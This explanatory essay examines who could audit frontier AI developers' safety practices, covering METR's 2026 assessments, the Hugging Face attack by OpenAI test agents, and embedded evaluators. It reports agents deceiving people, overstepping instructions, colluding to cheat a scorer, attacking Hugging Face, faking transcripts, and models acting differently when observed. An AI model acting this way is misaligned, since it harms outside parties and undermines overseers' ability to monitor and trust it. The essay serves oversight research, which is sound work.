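# Who could credibly audit frontier AI developers' safety practices

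## What a frontier safety audit asks of the auditor

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many have published a safety framework, a set of rules they write for themselves about finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a system that people can no longer control. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted twelve companies with such a framework by May 2025.

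Under the usual framework, staff first test whether a new model crosses a capability threshold, for instance by giving substantial help to someone building a chemical weapon. If it does, the company must add safeguards and then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. All of this happens inside the company, so customers and governments cannot see whether anyone followed the rules, and often the company's own board can't either. Laws and agreements made in 2026, including in Illinois and at the White House, therefore call for outside checks, but they largely leave open who is fit to carry them out.

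### Audits, evaluations and certificates

A safety audit is an outsider's check of a developer's safety claims and practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account of such audits, defines them as using deep but secure access to non-public information both to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying claims is not enough because a company could claim only that it "thought about safety" before a release, which would be easy to verify but nearly worthless to know.

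Homewood and colleagues make a related distinction between compliance and adequacy, and a company can pass a review of one but fail a review of the other. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its own framework, while an adequacy review checks whether following that framework faithfully would keep the risk down.

An evaluation is narrower than either. It tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example with a set of virology problems or an attempt to make the model break into a practice network. Evaluations are often part of an audit, but even a sound one can mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe a company whose flagship product tests well while nobody examines an internal model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. The company might also change a filter or add a tool after the test, so that the result no longer describes what customers are using.

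Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Technology companies commonly advertise such certificates but show the audit report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. An outsider can learn from the certificate that the company met the standard, but not whether it held back a model that crossed a danger threshold.

Readers of an audit want what accountants call assurance, which is a signed, evidence-based opinion on whether something meets stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues propose four degrees of it, called AI Assurance Levels, and each level requires much more of the auditor than the one below.

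| Level | Time and access | What could still slip through | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to versions of one system, a few internal documents | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | One organisation or a small team |
| 2, moderate | Months; some view of model internals, decision records, interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors |
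| 3, high | Years; full access to models and relevant staff | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several accredited auditors, with money from someone other than the developer |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods nobody has thought of yet | Lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement |

In January 2026 they judged that existing practice reached level 1, the lowest level, at best. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for a level 1 audit to several million dollars a year at the highest level.

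### The work of one audit

Suppose a developer has released a model after concluding that it gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, and an auditor has several months to check that conclusion.

The first step in an audit is to turn the framework into requirements that someone can check. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a company that promises its safety case (the written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) will stay accurate after release. That promise is too vague to assess, so the company or a firm it hires breaks it into controls with yes-or-no answers, such as whether two named people monitor the safety case and whether someone reviews the threats every quarter. The auditor then tests a random sample of these controls. This work is routine for accountants but may be new to even an excellent machine-learning researcher.

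The auditor must also read the risk assessment and look for flaws in its reasoning and evidence. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes several that can occur. Its publisher, the Frontier Model Forum, is the developers' own industry body, so the list is not hostile to them. Writers can treat a failure to find danger as proof that there is none, or use the evidence that suits them and dismiss the rest. A test meant to measure the ability to make a weapon can measure knowledge of textbook microbiology instead. Spotting that last flaw takes a biologist who also understands test design, while the others call for someone practised at finding faults in safety arguments.

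To test the model, the auditor re-runs some of the developer's evaluations, especially any that came out just below a threshold, and then tries its own methods. This needs engineers who are good at elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. They may also need a version of the model without its safeguards, because refusals can hide what it knows. The auditor has to repeat tests because, as Fathom, an AI governance group, explains in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, the same input can produce different outputs after a change of settings or by chance. The Frontier Model Forum adds that replication often exposes errors in the original testing or shows that the model reacts strongly to small changes in wording.

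Auditing security takes different specialists from evaluating models. A developer may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, comparatively exposed. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards. Penetration testers, who break into computer systems at the owner's invitation, know how to look for such weaknesses. Their field is far more mature than AI evaluation, though it is less mature on threats specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the security findings even when a separate firm has produced them, so that dividing the work leaves no gaps.

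The auditor has to interview staff to learn what happened in the week before a launch, because documents show only what was supposed to happen. Homewood and colleagues write that staff may hold back because they fear retaliation, have pay that rises with the company's value, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Private interviews and whistleblower protections help, as does an experienced interviewer. Lawyers who run internal investigations have more of this experience than almost anyone in AI.

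Finally, the auditor reviews the release decision, comparing the test results with the release checklist, the record of who raised concerns, and the sign-offs to determine whether the company met its own conditions before release. Sometimes those conditions are too vague to judge. OpenAI's first framework, for example, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative". The auditor may then have to report that nobody could determine compliance. This step requires professional judgement and a willingness to give a paying client unwelcome findings.

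### Four tests for a candidate

An auditor needs enough technical competence for a given task that its people could find a mistake the developer's own experts had missed or hidden. An auditor that only runs a test kit supplied by the developer and records the score does not meet this standard. Brundage and colleagues expect any auditor to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and to bring in specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. One organisation will rarely have all this expertise, so competence often has to be judged for the whole team, including outside specialists.

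An auditor is independent if no money, control, ties or hopes of employment could bias its findings. A candidate passes if it could publish a damning report without risking income, access or future jobs it depends on. A company's internal audit department fails this test, as does a firm that earns much of its revenue from one developer. Other professions often set the threshold for that share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, though Brundage and colleagues suspect that a field with so few clients may need a higher figure. They also want the fee to be the same whatever the auditor finds. Because an auditor may still hope to be hired again, they want research into other ways of paying.

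Security clearance is a government's permission for a person or organisation to see classified information. The test is whether enough of the candidate's people hold the clearance that the task requires. Every auditor must also be able to keep a client's trade secrets, but that is a separate requirement. A candidate that fails the clearance test can still be fit for most of an audit. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance, because an evaluation can measure something unclassified, such as how well a model helps with troubleshooting in the laboratory. For the most sensitive material, however, they think large-scale work in the private sector is impossible.

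An auditor has scale if it can audit every developer that needs it, in enough depth, and repeat the work when the models change. A group that can audit one company very well once a year lacks scale if six companies release new models in the same quarter. Scale is hard to achieve because experts are scarce.

### When knowledge and independence pull apart

The people who know most about how a frontier developer works have often worked for one. Miles Brundage, for example, was at OpenAI before he co-founded AVERI, a nonprofit research institute that promotes frontier AI auditing. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute's donors include several current and former employees of frontier companies, though no donor provides a majority of its funding. AVERI does not intend to become a regular auditor, but an auditor with the same history would score well on competence and have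 to answer questions about its independence.

Many experts own equity in the companies they would audit, which makes the problem worse. Because many of those companies are not publicly traded, a former employee may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues concede that excluding all of these experts could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, they would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose their holdings.

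Further proposed safeguards would require auditors to disclose their financial and advisory ties, ideally in a public register. Standard terms of engagement would replace today's privately negotiated contracts, so that a developer could not shop around for the auditor who accepts the least access or gives the developer the most control over publication. People moving between a developer and an auditing body, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period. Where a long wait would rule out too many experts, someone who recently left a developer could still work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. Organisations could also form a consortium, in which a large professional firm supplies the audit method and a specialist group supplies the knowledge of AI.

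The subcontractor arrangement needs the closest scrutiny. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could serve as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, and they suggest making the lead sign the findings. Signing gives the lead a reason to check the work, but a lead who lacks technical knowledge can't challenge what the former employee reports. The lead therefore needs technical competence as well as independence. With a consortium, the risk is that it may be unclear which organisation is responsible for a mistake.

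None of these measures fully deals with access. Unless a rule guarantees access, an evaluator still needs the developer's goodwill to test next year's model, regardless of what shares the evaluator owns.

### Matching the task to the candidate

Thurnherr and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, take up a smaller question: who should develop a given evaluation in the first place. They announce nine criteria, though their list has eight entries. Half concern the risk:

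- how specialised the necessary expertise is
- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently anyone needs the evaluation
- how far the developer of the evaluation has an incentive to prevent the harm

The rest concern the method:

- how much access to the model the work takes
- what it costs
- what skill in testing it requires
- how easily a public body could verify that the finished evaluation works

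Their worked examples also weigh how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method.

They apply the criteria in two steps, first finding out who can do the job and then choosing among those candidates by speed and independence. If the best-placed candidate has a conflict of interest, they consider whether a public body would notice a defective evaluation. This last step is a useful addition to the four tests because independence matters less where someone else can check the result.

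Two of their examples concern the same danger but assign the work to different groups, so the subject of an evaluation does not alone determine who should do it. An evaluation of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons may draw on classified data and needs extensive access to the model, and they would have government institutes do this work themselves. They would have public bodies fund several outside groups to measure how much a model helps people using unclassified information, and perhaps require AI companies to develop some evaluations too.

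Four kinds of candidate could take on parts of a safety audit:

- Specialist evaluation nonprofits, such as METR, design tests of dangerous capabilities and have run them on models before release, but they are small.
- The large accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four), have the staff and the habits of formal auditing, and in 2025 Homewood and colleagues rated their expertise in AI as low.
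- Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can work with classified information; both countries belong to the ten-member network described in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).
- University researchers have many of the technical skills and form a large pool of talent, though Brundage and colleagues think they would need extra training before they could audit.

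## Specialist nonprofits and METR's 2026 assessments of developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies AI agents, systems that work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. The group started as a project of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and became independent at the end of 2023. It was once careful not to call itself an auditor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, without any of the formal access commitments that METR thought outside evaluators should have.

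METR published half a dozen assessments of developers between May and November 2026. They are good evidence of how a specialist nonprofit performs when a company gives it access, though what METR checked varied a lot between them.

### The Frontier Risk Report

The broadest of these assessments is the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models internally. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* notes that METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

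METR was concerned about a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It broke the question down into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess agents' means, METR ran six benchmarks (four of its own) and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, agents must rebuild a complex program without seeing its source code, and they completed some rebuilds that would take a person weeks. Agents generally did best on tasks where progress is easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, skills an agent would need to stay hidden.

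To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from the companies' public documents, private disclosures to METR, and cheating it caught in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

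Opportunity depended on whether anyone would notice what a model was doing. METR used information about the models' architecture to argue that none of the companies' best models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. If both points are true, a monitor that reads the reasoning will probably work. METR has also tested the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new weaknesses in both.

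Because the agents could do weeks of engineering and overstepped when a task was hard, they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. But they were bad at stealth and reasoned in plain text, so they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

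METR set out to measure risk, not to check whether any of the four companies had followed its own safety framework. It assessed whole companies, including models they use only internally, and it thinks periodic assessments of this kind are more promising than testing one model just before its release. The weakness of the assessments is that they rely on what the companies say. For example, part of the argument about monitoring would fail if a developer had trained its models to produce tidy-looking reasoning, and the evidence METR lists on that point is a statement from the developer.

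### Checking Anthropic's argument

METR's review, published on May 8, was much narrower. One section of Anthropic's February risk report had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

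METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes that survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% gave the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Staff could tell from the survey's title and headings which danger level the company hoped to rule out. Five people at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up with them to clarify what they had meant. METR had no reason to think the company pressured them heavily, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

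Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) rated this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR dropped the point from an updated review, which it wrote expecting Anthropic to correct the text.

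Anthropic's reasoning was also flawed. It argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, and treated that as enough. METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this conclusion on its own earlier tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any relevant science. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

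METR judged whether a written argument supported its conclusion, which fits neither category neatly. It did not check compliance with a framework or take a new measurement of risk. The work was close to what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review, but of one argument instead of a whole framework. METR found a small factual error that Anthropic's own review process had missed, which is an encouraging sign of METR's competence. METR was also open about not looking deeply into Anthropic's assumption that AI research could serve as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

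### The pace of research at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks inside the same company, Anthropic, measuring how much AI was speeding up its research and development. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

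METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup may be quite different on messier work without clear right answers.

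On November 5, the same day as that assessment, METR published a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the company's August report. Of all METR's work, this review comes closest to a compliance check. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

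The public and private versions of the August report help to explain why an outsider was useful. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Nobody without the private version could have made that correction. Still, "plausible" falls short of a finding that a company broke its rules. A full compliance review would also ask what the framework requires at that threshold and whether the company did it.

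Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for a third review from this period, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that requires them to break into each target program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat, and about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging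 Face, largely to look for clues about how the automated scorer worked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes in unusual detail how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, studied what the agents had done. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises and about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To check the new set for completeness, they used a method familiar from financial auditing, drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

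The terms were restrictive, though. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR's earlier requirements for a thorough investigation included the ability to run every model involved and to search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model because the company had deactivated it, and the scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

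The investigators also had far too much to read, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking label, and the analysis did not explicitly state that this was malicious and deceptive. They noticed no outright lies in the analysis but could not rule them out.

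The six days of work produced a reconstruction of an event. It did not estimate future risk or check compliance, and the agreement excluded the safeguards and the company's response, which a compliance reviewer would examine first. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for these limits. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law requiring this after serious incidents if companies won't agree.

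### What the companies could cut

Every one of these assessments used confidential information, so every one gave the company some control over the published text.

| Published in 2026 | Assessment | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 | Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Veto publication, or redact | No redactions |
| May 19 | Frontier Risk Report | Read a private report first, then approve which non-public evidence METR could use | METR published its conclusions on all four companies together |
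| August 26 | Hugging Face incident | Redact non-public information | OpenAI limited direct quotation of agents' reasoning to 30 snippets and removed details of how it trained the main model |
| October 20 | Review of the misalignment section | Veto publication, or redact | No redactions; minor changes of wording and method |
| November 5 | Pace of research at Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

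A company's veto over publication matters even if it is never used, because the public would never see a review that the company blocked. In the spring, Anthropic softened this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a long silence would have looked odd. METR said then that it wanted companies to have only the power to redact. The November terms look like progress towards that, because they let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

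But readers are least able to inspect the evidence behind the assessment with the deepest access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the missing material was left out because it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, as rivals would certainly read the report. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement on trust, which makes METR's independence more important.

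### Money, ties and access

METR does well on financial independence. It relies mainly on donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding scheme housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AISI, and a contract with the European AI Office brings in a little more. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, a frontier company's employees.

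AISI, one of the listed funders, also tests some of the same developers' models. Its funding gives METR no obvious reason to go easy on a developer, but if METR and AISI reach the same verdict on a model, those verdicts aren't wholly independent.

The companies do give METR free use of their models. In the six days at OpenAI, the investigators used about $400,000 worth. METR could have paid for that, since it was roughly half of one per cent of what it had just raised, but it could not have bought the other help OpenAI gave. OpenAI raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute and switched off the filters that had blocked their work on hacking. They could hardly have got through the transcripts in the time without the higher limit, and they call switching off the filters crucial.

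METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in each assessment. Personal ties are harder to address than financial ones. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, has sold her shares in the company, but when she left she signed an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which lawyers have since told her is unlikely to be enforceable. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes that admission and compares it with the rules for accountants, under which a past romance or shared home with someone at the audited company would normally count as a conflict of interest.

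METR fails the test of independence on access, since it can enter a company only with the company's consent. Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The disclosure is to METR's credit, and I doubt any accounting firm has ever published one like it, but rules on auditor independence exist to remove this kind of pressure.

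### Do evaluators end up serving the companies?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction think outside testing of models does harm. They argue that testing helps only if a bad result has consequences, and they know of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a company to delay or restrict a model. They say testing also takes money and talent that could go into campaigning for laws. They think a company should have to show that its research is safe before continuing, whereas evaluators assume it may continue until somebody demonstrates a danger. They also argue that evaluators have reason to keep quiet, because companies decide who gets access, when and on what terms, yet the evaluators' reputation for independence reassures the public.

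Defenders of evaluation answer that AI laws do exist, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped bring some of them about. Legislators find it easier to require outside checks when somebody already knows how to do them. Evaluators' findings also reach legislators. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president gave evidence to a subcommittee about the Hugging Face attack five weeks after METR published its account. The burden of proof already lies with the public wherever an activity is legal until a law restricts it. People move between regulators and industry in finance too, because few others understand the subject.

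Gyges makes a more limited case against Anthropic's plan to place METR staff inside the company, arguing that METR isn't independent enough and lacks the staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

METR's record weakens the claim that evaluators keep quiet, since it said publicly that Anthropic had misdescribed a survey and had plausibly crossed its own warning line. The complaint that evaluators lack authority still holds. METR published those findings under terms Anthropic had agreed to, a developer that expects a bad assessment can decline to take part, and METR cannot order anyone to hold back a model. A law could supply that authority without changing METR's skills, so the complaint is a better argument for compulsory access than for doing without evaluators.

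Cotra (2026), who works at METR but speaks only for herself, raises a different doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. If she is right, the most any auditor can honestly offer on this risk for now is an expert judgement with its reasoning disclosed, and heavy redaction does more damage than it would in a mature field.

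### Apollo Research, Transluce and other specialists

METR chooses not to take company money, but other specialists see the matter differently. Apollo Research, which began on philanthropic funding, is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as their counterparts in larger and older industries are. Payment could support many more evaluators than donors will. But evaluators would then have clients who could take their business elsewhere, a problem METR has avoided.

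The other groups in the field cover subjects that METR does not. SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risk, an area where METR says it lacks expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both SecureBio and METR among the company's evaluators. Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are working against their developers. It lent METR the third investigator for its work at OpenAI.

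Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. In August 2026 it reported that models behave differently depending on who the user seems to be. An auditor who asks the questions a safety researcher would ask may therefore measure behaviour that customers never encounter, however competent or independent the auditor is.

The Hugging Face agents similarly reasoned at length about who would read the record of their actions. They wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would go through their transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. About 7% faked some entries, all in small tests as far as the investigators could tell.

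To address this, an assessor can make the same request to a model while posing as a student, a customer and a company engineer, and compare the answers. It can also give more weight to records of ordinary use than to staged tests, as METR did when it used real incidents to make its case about motive. The developer owns those records, so using them requires more access, which the company is free to refuse.

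## Evaluators embedded in the company under Anthropic's 2026 proposal

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outsiders much more of that access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that developers should improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do enormous damage. Someone has to be able to check that developers are slowing down, so his plan began with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work at a developer for a long period with access close to that of its staff.

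Amodei wants these evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. They would also help assess whether models behave as their developers intend, by examining both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require those rivals to do the same.

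According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove findings simply because they were unfavourable.

### What Anthropic has done since

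Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for this work. Anthropic also conceded that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

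METR came next, and on October 15 Anthropic said it had started to give a six-person METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the team with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic has no veto over what the team publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). That is a real improvement on METR's reviews earlier in the year, when Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether.

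Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is not very independent by this standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but was not yet available.

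The best evidence of what an embedded team can do comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which began on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's effort at about two and a half full-time staff. The team had close to the access required for level 2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, but METR used that access mainly to measure the pace of research. Checking the company's safety practices as a whole would take much longer, or many more people.

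### Why work inside the company

Anthropic already publishes a lot about its models, but Amodei argues that the volume doesn't solve the problem. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the key admission from his essay, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An outsider who receives a 300-page risk report can find faults in its reasoning, as METR did in the spring, but cannot easily discover experiments that the company didn't write up.

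An embedded evaluator can watch a model change during training, follow a decision while people are still debating it, and ask an engineer why a test was dropped. Written records often leave out such details, usually for innocent reasons. The records can also differ from what the company tells the public, as the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report did.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who by his own count has audited some 30 AI companies, is one of the plan's sharpest critics, yet he agrees that documents are not enough. He told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can get no more done than one given none. He says auditors mainly need access to people.

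Auditors might not need to be embedded in the company. They could instead interview staff privately on scheduled visits. They would miss impromptu conversations and would have to know in advance whom to ask, but they would also have less time to form friendships that could compromise their independence.

Access helps only evaluators who can interpret what they see. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar point about the METR arrangement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Chiodo goes further and wants an audit team to have a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit a job they don't understand. By that standard, six people at a company of thousands can cover only a small part of the work.

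Working inside the company may make it harder for evaluators to see how a model treats other users. In Transluce's tests of how models treat different users, the differences were small on average, but answers to apparent AI company employees tended to be more cautious, with longer and more critical reasoning. An evaluator who tests a model through the company's internal tools may look like one of these employees. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and that newer ones no longer do.

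Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this if the company lets them read records of ordinary use. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't help anticipate new problems, so the evaluators would still need to design their own tests.

### Friendship and capture

Chiodo worries mainly that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and who enjoy staff drinks on Friday nights, will after a while find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Overseers are captured when they come to see things as the people they oversee do. This can happen without bribes or threats, and sometimes without the overseers noticing.

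Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors inside banks. Gyges finds the comparison absurd. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas METR's staff work for a nonprofit that Anthropic can ask to leave. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but Anthropic's promise is voluntary and the company could withdraw it.

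Gyges also thinks METR was too close to Anthropic before any evaluators were embedded there, citing METR's funding as well as the friendships it has disclosed. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute. That money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. A former chief executive of Coefficient Giving now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the donor always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. The chain is too indirect to show that Anthropic has any hold over METR, but it does show that the field's organisations and funders are closely connected, and that a ban on taking company money doesn't remove every financial link.

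Nuclear power is a closer comparison than banking. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Federal rules require the owner to give them office space and access equivalent to that of regular employees, which is almost word for word what Amodei promised. But the inspectors are government employees whom the owner cannot dismiss, and the commission moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't become too attached to one plant.

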